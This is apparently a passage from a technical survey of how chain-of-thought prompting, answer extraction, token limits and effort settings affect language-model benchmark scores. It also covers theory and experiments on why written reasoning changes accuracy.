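| Phi-3.5-mini | 70.1 | 70.9 | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.0 | 58.0 | −4.4 | −0.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 45.2 | 46.7 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.8 | 44.9 | −5.4 | +0.6 |
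| Llama-2-7B | 37.7 | 43.7 | −5.4 | +0.4 |

Writing out steps lowered the scores of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B by 4 to 5 points when answers were extracted with patterns, but made almost no difference when they were extracted with xFinder. Most of the apparent drop came from answers that the patterns missed.

Human readers agreed more with xFinder than with the patterns on chain-of-thought replies (89.7 for the larger version of xFinder and 84.3 for the patterns, on the same agreement scale as before). But xFinder's errors tend to favour the models. The readers found no valid answer in 29 of 250 chain-of-thought replies, often because the reply contradicted itself, and xFinder frequently supplied a letter for such replies anyway. When Molfese and colleagues gave it 1,000 replies whose final answer contradicted the reasoning, the larger version flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid.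 It sometimes chose an option from text that only listed all the options, and it was right more often than chance, which means it was partly answering the questions itself.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied five reasoning models on MMLU with five rules for extracting the answer. The models' ranking changed with the rule. The strictest rule ranked the three Qwen3 models 8B, 32B, 14B from best to worst, while a version that accepted more phrasings ranked them 14B, 32B, 8B.

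Jo and colleagues propose a method called Answer Regeneration. The program gives the model its own reasoning back, adds "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the options with the reasoning mode off. This raised every model's score above the result from its best text rule:

| Model | Reasoning off | Best text rule | Answer Regeneration | Gap, best rule | Gap, regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
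| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | 87.1 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 11.8 | 15.8 |

With the best rules for extracting answers from text, Qwen3-32B scores higher than Qwen3-14B when reasoning is off and lower when reasoning is on. The ranking reverses because the rules extract more of the 32B model's answers incorrectly, and the reversal disappears with Answer Regeneration.

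The extra step can give the model a second attempt at the question when the reasoning is unfinished. But Qwen3-32B still scored 86.3% when the tiny Qwen3-0.6B regenerated the answers, and a model that small could hardly have answered so many questions itself. Jo and colleagues also checked 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed, and the regenerated answer matched the human reading far more often than the other method's answer did.

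Training can change where a model puts its answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The trained models more often put their answer in a box, which is where several public extraction programs look first. In four pairs of 7B models scored with these programs, the trained versions showed large gains on multiple-choice exams outside mathematics. When a single extractor read answers both inside and outside the box, 82% of the measured gain disappeared. For a 32B pair with a different training recipe, only about 2% disappeared. Lyu generated new replies with the paper's own prompts, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to developers' published scores.

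### Replies that run out of room

If a model's reasoning uses up the token limit before the model writes an answer, the extraction rule has nothing to find and the question counts as wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this often happens when an evaluator copies the limit from a test of models that don't reason at length.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, express accuracy under a limit of b tokens as:

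accuracy(b) = F(b) · α_c + [1 − F(b)] · α_t

F(b) is the share of chains that finish within the limit, α_c is the accuracy of those chains, and α_t is the accuracy of the ones cut short. They tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens. Only 37.4% of its chains finished, with an accuracy of 99.0%. The program guessed an answer from the text of the others and was right 31.8% of the time:

0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%

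With its thinking mode off, the same model scored 93.1%, using 152 tokens on average. The two modes scored the same at 2,048 tokens, but an evaluator who knew only the first two scores would conclude that reasoning lowers the model's score by 36 points. The 99.0% probably overstates how well the model would do on the remaining questions if it had more tokens, since easy questions tend to need shorter chains.

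Token limits lower some models' scores much more than others'. At the same limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% with thinking off and 18.4% with it on, because only 0.7% of its chains finished. Nie and colleagues attribute this to larger models writing longer chains, but their 27B model also belongs to a newer generation than their 8B one, so size may not be the whole explanation. *Broken Chains* (2026) cut the token allowance to 10% of its best value in a test on competition mathematics. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models fell to 0%, while Grok still scored 83%.

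The same problem occurs when the model has to choose from a list. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) reports that short output limits left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models without a readable choice. Letting the models finish and then asking for the choice in a fixed format made 96% to 100% of the replies usable. Scores for models that don't reason at length hardly changed.

A token limit on replies can also distort comparisons between topics. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o scored 98% on a familiar logical operation and 44% on an invented one when its replies were limited to 256 tokens. The invented operation made its replies longer, and with a limit of 2,048 tokens it scored 100% on that operation.

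Even a generous token limit can cut off a few replies. Jo and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, and the share of unfinished chains ranged from 2.8% (Qwen3-32B) to 6.8% (R1-Qwen3-8B), mostly because the model had started repeating itself.

### Effort settings

Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, which makes them write shorter or longer chains. A token limit cuts a chain off even if the model hasn't answered yet, whereas a model on low effort normally still reaches an answer, though it may check its work less.

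Lowering the reasoning effort reduces some models' scores more than others'. In Jo and colleagues' results with Answer Regeneration, turning reasoning off entirely lowers Qwen3-32B's score by 8.7 points and R1-Llama-8B's by 15.8. Intermediate levels are hard to compare because each developer defines its own, and one model's "high" may use several times as many tokens as another's. Lambert argues that comparisons should control for the number of tokens, but says this is not yet common practice.

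High effort can lower a model's score if the token limit stays the same. Suppose 98% of a model's chains finish on low effort and 85% of those are right, while on high effort 80% finish and 92% of those are right. If unfinished chains get no marks, the score falls from 83.3% to 73.6%, even though the model is more accurate on the chains it finishes. Another model that writes shorter chains could score higher after the same change.

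## Models that reason when asked only for the answer

Many models write out some reasoning even when asked for only the answer. This tends to raise their answer-only scores and make the gap between answer-only and chain-of-thought scores look smaller. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons that used direct answers as the baseline and found that only four had limited what the model could write. They then ran a large experiment to find out how much this matters.

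### The experiment

The main test used 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. If a model had a built-in reasoning mode, the researchers turned it off. Each model answered every question in three ways:

- For chain of thought, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step."
- For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working. The model could still write up to 1,024 tokens.
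- For a forced answer, the program used the same prompt but wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply, then stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

One MATH-500 question required dividing 10 by 2/3. Asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens, starting with an explanation that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When the program wrote the start of the reply for it, the model put "10 × 3/2" in the answer box. The scoring accepted only a finished number, so this counted as wrong.

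The researchers repeated the experiment with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, some of them duplicates, and averaged the results. They used GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, and 25 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They saved a fourth set, HotpotQA, until the other analyses were finished, to test their findings on new data. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Because some answers are long names, forced answers could run to 64 tokens. Only BIG-Bench Hard includes tasks with lettered options, and most of the questions were not multiple-choice.

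### How often models reasoned anyway

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it has more than 16 tokens, the usual limit for a forced answer. A model's w is the percentage of its requested answers that are long. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer may just restate the question, so a language model judge checked 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step towards the answer, such as a calculation, that was not already in the question. The last column below is the product of the first two percentages.

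| Exam | Average w | Long answers with a reasoning step | All requested answers with a reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | about 27% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% | about 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% | about 14% |

At most 1% of short answers contained such a step, so leaving them out of the last column makes little difference. The judge agreed with each of two human raters on about 85% of answers, and the raters agreed with each other on 82%.

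The extra writing helped: on the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of their requested answers were right, compared with 17.7% of their forced answers and 46.9% of their chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. Short requested answers were right slightly less often than forced ones (24.3% compared with 27.9%). Models were also more likely to write at length on harder questions, where a quick answer is most likely to be wrong.

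### The effect on the gap

The clearest example is Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 problems, 79% of its requested answers were long. The judge read 80 of its long answers from GSM8K and MATH-500, and all of them contained reasoning. The model's chain-of-thought accuracy was 2.7 points higher than its accuracy with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. Because the model wrote out reasoning on most of the problems in both the chain-of-thought and requested-answer settings, the 2.7-point gap doesn't show how much written reasoning helps it with competition mathematics.

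A simple formula relates the two gaps. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers and R its accuracy with requested answers. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then:

R = wC + (1 − w)F

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

The right-hand side of the second line, the corrected gap, uses the gap against forced answers to estimate the gap against requested answers. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the estimate is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

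The formula can also be used backwards to estimate the gap against forced answers, but less accurately. Dividing 2.7 by 0.21 gives 12.9 points, whereas the true gap was 16.0, because the division multiplies any error by almost five. If w is 100%, the gap against requested answers gives no information about the gap against forced ones.

Qwen4-Max also answered 100 questions from each of the four sets under all the templates. In the table, w for HotpotQA counts answers longer than 64 tokens.

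| Exam | w | Requested | Forced | Chain of thought | Gap, requested | Gap, forced | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Judging by requested answers, this model benefits most from chain of thought on BIG-Bench Hard. With forced answers, MATH-500 is almost level with it.

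### Which model has the larger gap

Some models reason unasked far more than others, so switching from requested to forced answers can change which of two models appears to benefit more from chain of thought. Among the 406 pairs of the 29 models, the switch reversed the order of 83 pairs on GSM8K (20%) and 84 on MATH-500 (21%). On BIG-Bench Hard, which used 28 of the models, it reversed 68 of 378 pairs (18%).

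In these reversals, the models change order by gap, not by accuracy. For example, a hypothetical model X scores 40% with forced answers, 60% with requested answers and 80% with chain of thought, while a hypothetical model Y scores 30%, 35% and 65%. The gap between chain of thought and forced answers is larger for X (40 points to Y's 35), and the gap between chain of thought and requested answers is larger for Y (30 points to X's 20), but X is more accurate in all three settings.

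Random variation explains few of the reversals. When the kind of answer stayed the same, two randomly chosen templates put 92% to 96% of pairs of models in the same order. On MATH-500, 314 pairs differed by more than 5 points under both kinds of answer, and 50 of those still reversed. Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, with 9 reversals in 45 comparisons across the three main exams. Size did not predict which of them would reason without being asked. On GSM8K, w was 41% for Llama 3.1 70B and practically zero for the much larger Mistral Large 3.

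The choice between requested and forced answers also affects claims about model size. Ariel and colleagues tested whether the gap grows as models get larger in eight model series. On MATH-500, it grew in seven series with requested answers but only four with forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it grew in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced answers.

### Where the correction works

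The researchers tested whether the correction could recover the order that requested answers give. It reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. The correction worked better on MATH-500 even though the formula's assumptions are only roughly true there. In the median model, long requested answers accounted for just under half of the difference between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy, whereas the formula assumes that they account for all of it.

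On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only under lenient scoring. When correct answers counted even outside the required box, it cut the number of wrong pairs from 85 to 47. Under strict scoring, which accepted only boxed answers, the number went from 68 to 70. Models often left out the box when they gave a short answer on request, so under strict scoring these answers scored much lower than forced ones, for which the program had already opened the box.

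The correction failed on HotpotQA, where there were 84 wrong pairs before it and 88 after. Length is a poor sign of reasoning when the answers are long, and only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed 87% of the answers that did contain reasoning. Chain of thought also added a median of only 0.7 points over forced answers on this exam, so tiny differences were enough to change the order of two models.

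### Rewording the request and adding examples

Evaluators ask for a bare answer in many ways, and models respond differently to each. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings of the request on all 29 models, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On GSM8K, the average advantage of requested over forced answers ranged from 6.8 to 17.8 points depending on the wording. Changing the wording reversed 13% of pairs when the gap was calculated with requested answers, but only 1% when it was calculated with forced answers.

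This test also gives the best evidence that the reasoning itself raises the scores. On GSM8K, w differed by at least 20 points between wordings for 13 of the models. All 13 were more accurate when they wrote more long answers, while their forced accuracy hardly changed.

At one extreme, when the prompt did not mention working, every answer on GSM8K was long, and switching to forced answers reversed half of the pairs. At the other, a prompt that forbade any working "under any circumstances" still got long answers a third of the time, and the switch reversed 16% of pairs.

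Solved examples can have an even stronger effect than a change of wording. When the researchers added five solved GSM8K questions that showed only the answers, average accuracy fell by 5.7 points for requested answers and rose by 2.9 points for forced ones. The examples nearly eliminated unrequested reasoning, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%. Requested answers therefore lost the benefit of that reasoning, which forced answers never had. An evaluator could correctly report that five-shot prompting hurts or helps, depending on whether the answers were requested or forced.

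On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of examples raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring but only 1.4 points under lenient scoring, so most of the apparent improvement came from models learning to put their answers in the box.

### What carries over to letter exams

This problem can't occur with letter-probability scoring, because the model doesn't write anything. A five-shot prompt whose examples give only the answer letter probably prevents most of it too, if models respond as they did on GSM8K. The risk is greatest when an instruction-tuned model writes a reply to a zero-shot prompt.

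Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six such models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, yes/no questions and open-ended mathematics. They turned off each model's thinking mode, except for Gemini 3 Flash's, which they set to its lowest level. When the prompt asked only for the final answer in a box, 45.6% of the replies to multiple-choice questions contained a reasoning step. Adding an instruction to answer directly without any reasoning reduced this to 5.4%. On open-ended mathematics, the added instruction reduced the share from 99.7% to 62.0%.

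Models are therefore less likely to reason against instructions on letter exams than on the mathematics sets that supplied most of Ariel and colleagues' evidence, and the answer options seem to be part of the reason. Lei and colleagues tested numerical questions from the two exams with and without their options. When told not to reason, Qwen3-4B gave only an answer to 63.4% of the questions with options and to 13.4% of those without.

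Even with the strict instruction to give only the answer, models differ in how often they reason. GPT-5.4 gave a bare answer to every multiple-choice question, while Qwen3-32B reasoned in 0.7% of its replies and Qwen3-235B in 27.0%. The two Qwen models' gaps between answer-only and chain-of-thought scores would therefore not be evenly comparable.

If an evaluator only turns the thinking mode off, the gap can be misleading within a single exam. The gaps in this table are calculated from Lei and colleagues' MMLU scores for Qwen3-32B, with the thinking-mode score as the chain-of-thought result:

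| Subject area | Thinking on | Thinking off | Told not to reason | Gap, thinking off | Gap, told not to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 77.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 | +5.7 | +6.0 |
| Social sciences | 90.2 | 88.3 | 87.9 | +1.9 | +2.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 89.9 | 91.3 | 84.0 | −1.4 | +5.9 |

Reasoning seems to help in the humanities and slightly hurt in science and mathematics when compared with the model with thinking off. It helps equally in both when compared with the model under the strict instruction. With thinking off, the model still wrote out reasoning in 59.7% of its science and mathematics replies, compared with 4.1% in the humanities. A limit of 4,096 tokens probably cut off some of the longer chains of thought when thinking was on, so the true gaps may be larger.

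Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found even more reasoning on GPQA Diamond, where 96% to 100% of replies from three Qwen3 models contained it with thinking mode off. But the paper's sample prompt asks the model to reason step by step, so the result shows that turning thinking mode off doesn't prevent reasoning by itself, not that the models would still reason if asked only for the answer.

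In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) directly compare a mathematics exam with an exam answered with letters. They were studying how models extract an answer from a finished chain of thought, and as a control they removed the chain. In one version of the control, the model could write freely for up to 5,000 tokens. In the other, the program started the reply with "Thus, the answer is". The mathematics questions came from AIME 2025, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

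| Model | AIME 2025, free to write | AIME 2025, held to the answer | GPQA Diamond, free to write | GPQA Diamond, held to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 47.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 28.3 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.0 | 4.0 | 48.5 | 44.4 |

Two of the models solved a substantial share of the AIME problems without a supplied chain of thought, but solved none when they had to answer immediately. They must have been writing their own chain when none was supplied. On GPQA, only DeepSeek's 20-point difference is clearly larger than chance variation on 198 questions. Scores also don't fall as far on GPQA as on AIME, because guessing alone gets 25% on average.

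### Which flagship models can still turn reasoning off

Ariel and colleagues report that three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reject requests that set the reasoning effort to "none", and that GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't support that setting either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as models that do support it. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max can also still run without reasoning.

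OpenAI's API provides token probabilities for its flagship models only when the reasoning effort is set to "none", so letter-probability scoring does not solve this problem for them.

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so a reply of just the letter B may have taken thousands of tokens to produce. An evaluator who looked only at visible length would count it as a short answer, and w would be close to zero even for a model that reasoned on every question. The interface reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, and an evaluator needs to include them in the count. Ariel and colleagues checked that Qwen4-Max's replies had used none.

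Forced answers require an interface that lets the evaluator write the start of the reply. Lei and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash out of this part of their study because they couldn't confirm that either one allowed it.

### When forcing an answer changes the result

Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply prevents written reasoning, but it can also affect the model in other ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the most extreme case among Ariel and colleagues' 29 models. It seldom wrote long answers on MATH-500 (w was 4%), so its two answer-only scores should have been similar, but even under lenient scoring it scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Leaving this model out lowers the share of reversed pairs only slightly, to 18% on both mathematics sets.

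Starting a model's reply for it lowers the score more often than it raises it. Lei and colleagues began replies with "The answer is" and an open box, which reduced the average multiple-choice accuracy of four models from 77.7% to 59.9%. Some of this loss is intended, since the models could no longer reason first. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash often left the box empty or never closed it, and the scoring program found no usable answer in about 930 of its 2,000 replies. The model gave roughly 870 correct answers, which is 43.5% of all its replies but about 81% of the 1,070 or so usable ones.

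Qwen3-32B almost always obeyed the instruction not to reason and did not have these formatting problems. It averaged 69.2% over MMLU and MMLU-Pro when told not to reason, and 68.1% with forced answers on a smaller sample of the same exams. The two methods can agree closely if the model follows the instruction and the program can read its answers.

On an exam with fixed options, the evaluator can avoid unreadable answers by restricting the model to the valid options. Ariel and colleagues did this on BIG-Bench Hard, and switching between requested and forced answers still reversed 21% of pairs. Unreadable forced answers therefore can't be the main cause of the reversals on that exam.

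### What to report

The kind of answer Ariel and colleagues recommend depends on the purpose. If people will ask a model for short answers, they advise measuring the gap against requested answers, including any reasoning the model adds. They ask researchers who compare gaps to say how they obtained the direct answers and to report w for each model. w is easy to compute because it depends only on the lengths of the replies. On the mathematics exams, a count from 50 questions was almost perfectly correlated with the count from the full set. w is an upper limit on how often a model reasoned, since many long answers contain no reasoning.

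Measuring gaps against the wrong kind of answer can reduce accuracy. The researchers imagined a team that can run chain of thought on only a third of its models and wants to pick those with the largest gaps. If the team will use requested answers in practice but chooses models by their gaps against forced answers, it gives up an extra 13.1 points of accuracy per chosen model on MATH-500. The opposite mistake loses 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main exams.

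They suggest that a team get requested answers to half of the trial questions and forced answers to the other half if it doesn't yet know how it will use its models. In simulated trials of 100 questions, this reduced the worst-case loss on all four exams. On GSM8K, that loss fell from 2.8 points with the better single method to 1.8.

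## Why writing out steps changes accuracy

Writing out steps lets a model do more computation before it answers, and can help it recall facts that it misses when it answers immediately. The steps can also lower accuracy, because the model continues from what it has written, including its mistakes.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

Almost all current language models are transformers, which send each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The output of the top layer gives the probabilities for the next token. Each layer combines what the layer below computed for this token and for the ones before it. A hard question goes through the same number of layers as an easy one.

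Suppose an exam question says to start with 7, multiply by 8, subtract 9, multiply by 6, add 5 and divide by 7. The results are 56, 47, 282, 287 and 41, and each depends on the previous one. Suppose also that a model has 32 layers and needs eight for each operation, although real models don't divide their work so neatly. In the answer-only setting, the model has only reached 287 by the top layer, so it has to pick a letter without doing the division. Having many tokens in the question doesn't help, because a result from layer 8 at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 9 upwards. All five operations must therefore fit into the same 32 layers.

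In the chain-of-thought setting, the model can write "56" after the first operation. That token then passes through all 32 layers, and the model now only has to subtract 9. The text stores intermediate results, so the number of operations the model can do in sequence depends on how much it writes.

Writing out steps matters most when the model needs each result to get the next. It matters less for adding up 30 numbers, because the model can add many of them at the same time.

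### What longer chains make possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering. If n is the length of the question and t is the number of tokens written, then, leaving out small factors:

solvable in t operations ⊆ solvable with t written tokens ⊆ solvable in t² + n² operations

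The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the group on its left is also in the group on its right. The operations are those of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The first half of the formula means that a transformer can imitate such a machine by writing one token per operation. The second half gives an upper limit on how much more the transformer could do.

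*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing out its steps. Each token records what the machine did at one step. The transformer has no tape, so it uses these tokens to work out which symbol the machine should read next. It adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's current position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off what the machine wrote then.

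The table combines the two papers' results. The middle column gives a rough number of tokens for a question of 1,000 tokens.

| Length of the chain | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0 | Problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, such as finding which of two symbols is more common |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Essentially the same problems |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Also any task that requires updating one of a fixed number of states after each symbol |
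| Proportional to a power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Every problem that a computer can solve in a number of operations that grows as a power of n |
| Unlimited | no limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The second row shows the main change since 2023. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a very short chain of thought adds a little power, though they knew of no problem where it would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter result under which it adds none.

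One task in the third row is following five cups through a long series of swaps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps is enough. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained on serial tasks needed a great many layers or failed completely without steps. A transformer can also do the extra steps internally. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that runs its layers repeatedly before answering can match any fixed procedure that uses the same number of written steps.

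The claim that a transformer can't track the cups without writing out steps depends on a conjecture. Most researchers believe that fixed-depth circuits are much weaker than ordinary computers, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it. The theorems also describe transformers with ideal settings and questions of unlimited length. A large model may well be able to do the three or four operations in an exam question within its layers, and a model that can write out steps may still get them wrong. So the theory gives a reason to expect larger gaps on questions with long sequences of dependent steps, but it doesn't predict their size.

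### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, tested whether steps help a model work out what to do or help it do the work. One of the GSM8K problems they used says that Courtney counted 48 people, but Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The experiment had five conditions:

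| Condition | How the model plans | Who calculates, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Without writing | The model, without writing |
| Chain of thought | In words, as it goes along | The model, in writing |
| Plan and direct answer | As a formal plan | The model, without writing |
| Plan and chain of thought | As a formal plan | The model, in writing |
| Plan and tool | As a formal plan | An external program |

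For mathematics, the formal plan was a short Python program, and the external tool was Python. The problems came from GSM8K and from GSM8K-Hard, a version with larger numbers that models are less likely to have seen in training. The logic problems came from ContextHub and FOLIO. The model translated each one into logical formulas, which the theorem prover Z3 then solved.

For many of the models and problem sets, having a plan accounted for less than half of the improvement over direct answers. Accuracy rose most when the model also wrote out the calculation, especially in mathematics. This is expected given the limit on serial computation, because a model that has written the right program but must state its result immediately still has to do all the arithmetic in very few passes through its layers.

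The external solver did even better than chain of thought in most comparisons, although the scoring put it at a disadvantage. When the solver couldn't parse a plan, the question was marked wrong, or scored as a random guess if it was multiple choice. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a solver. However, the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning models make fewer arithmetic errors, so the solver's lead is probably smaller now.

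### Recalling a fact

Several experiments from 2026 show that reasoning models answer questions like "What is the capital of Australia?" better when they can reason first. Serial computation doesn't obviously explain this, because there is nothing to work out.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared three open models with reasoning on and off. They turned reasoning off by making the model produce an empty reasoning section. They tested the models on trivia questions from TriviaQA and real Google searches from Natural Questions, neither of which provides answer options.

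| Model | TriviaQA, off | TriviaQA, on | Natural Questions, off | Natural Questions, on | MATH, off | MATH, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 | 71.6 | 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 65.5 | 64.9 |

With reasoning on, the two larger models gained about 14 or 15 points on trivia. The smallest gained almost nothing, perhaps because it has few facts to recall. The MATH scores with reasoning off look too high for answers given without any steps, at least for Olmo and R1-Distill. These models probably still reasoned in their visible replies. If they also did so on some of the trivia questions, their true gains on trivia are larger than the measured ones.

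Models can also learn to recall better. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by rewarding correct final answers, and its score with reasoning on rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The model also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which it had not been trained on. Its reasoning became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often mentioned the right answer sooner.

### Stored facts that a model can't reach

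A model may fail a factual question because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in 13 models using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The researchers checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, with reasoning off. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two were about where Oasis first played, and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

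GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, this fell to 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with less than 20% of those it did not seem to have stored. Reasoning helped most with facts that were hardest to recall. Among the facts it had stored, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on those from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on those from popular ones.

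### Related facts, extra computation or a second attempt

Reasoning could help with recall in at least three ways. The model might write out related facts that make the answer easier to recall, it might use the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their meaning, or it might just get another try at the answer.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the first two with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of factual questions without answer options. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original.

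| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Filler alone produced 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained on the first set and 9.7 of the 11.2 on the second. Writing "Let me think." only once helped less, so the gain depends partly on the filler's length and not only on switching the reasoning mode on. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined. Earlier studies found no benefit from filler in older models, so newer models may have learned to use it during reasoning training.

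To test whether related facts help, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model had given a wrong name when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after seeing a list of the first nine. On both sets, real facts helped more than filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

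Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to related facts, but they mainly measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Exams normally mark one answer, and by that measure filler accounted for most of the benefit. Some lists of facts may also have still contained the right answer, because the researchers removed it only where a statement linked it to the question. The effects of facts and filler overlap, and how much each contributes is uncertain.

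Calderon and colleagues tested the second-attempt explanation by sampling eight answers to each question. If thinking only made the answers more varied, a model that had always missed a question might now get it right twice in eight tries, but not nearly every time. Models trained to reason did become more consistently right, so a second attempt can't be the main reason for their gains. The Gemma 3 models, which weren't trained to reason but were prompted to write steps, were instead right at least once on more questions and right nearly every time on fewer. Prompted steps may therefore affect recall differently from steps learned in training, although the two groups of models also differ in size and in many other ways.

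This benefit is probably smaller on multiple-choice exams, because the right answer is already in the prompt. Without options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when Calderon and colleagues asked about them in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With four options, reverse questions were no harder than original-direction ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. On MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, Hoshino and colleagues found that writing out steps raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.69 points, close to its gain on the knowledge subjects of MMLU.

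### Mistakes that carry forward

A model continues from its own earlier steps, so one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, all the steps are right in 82% of ten-step chains (0.98¹⁰) but in only 36% of 50-step chains (0.98⁵⁰). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues that uses this kind of error accumulation to explain why accuracy often rises with chain length and then falls. They also found that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

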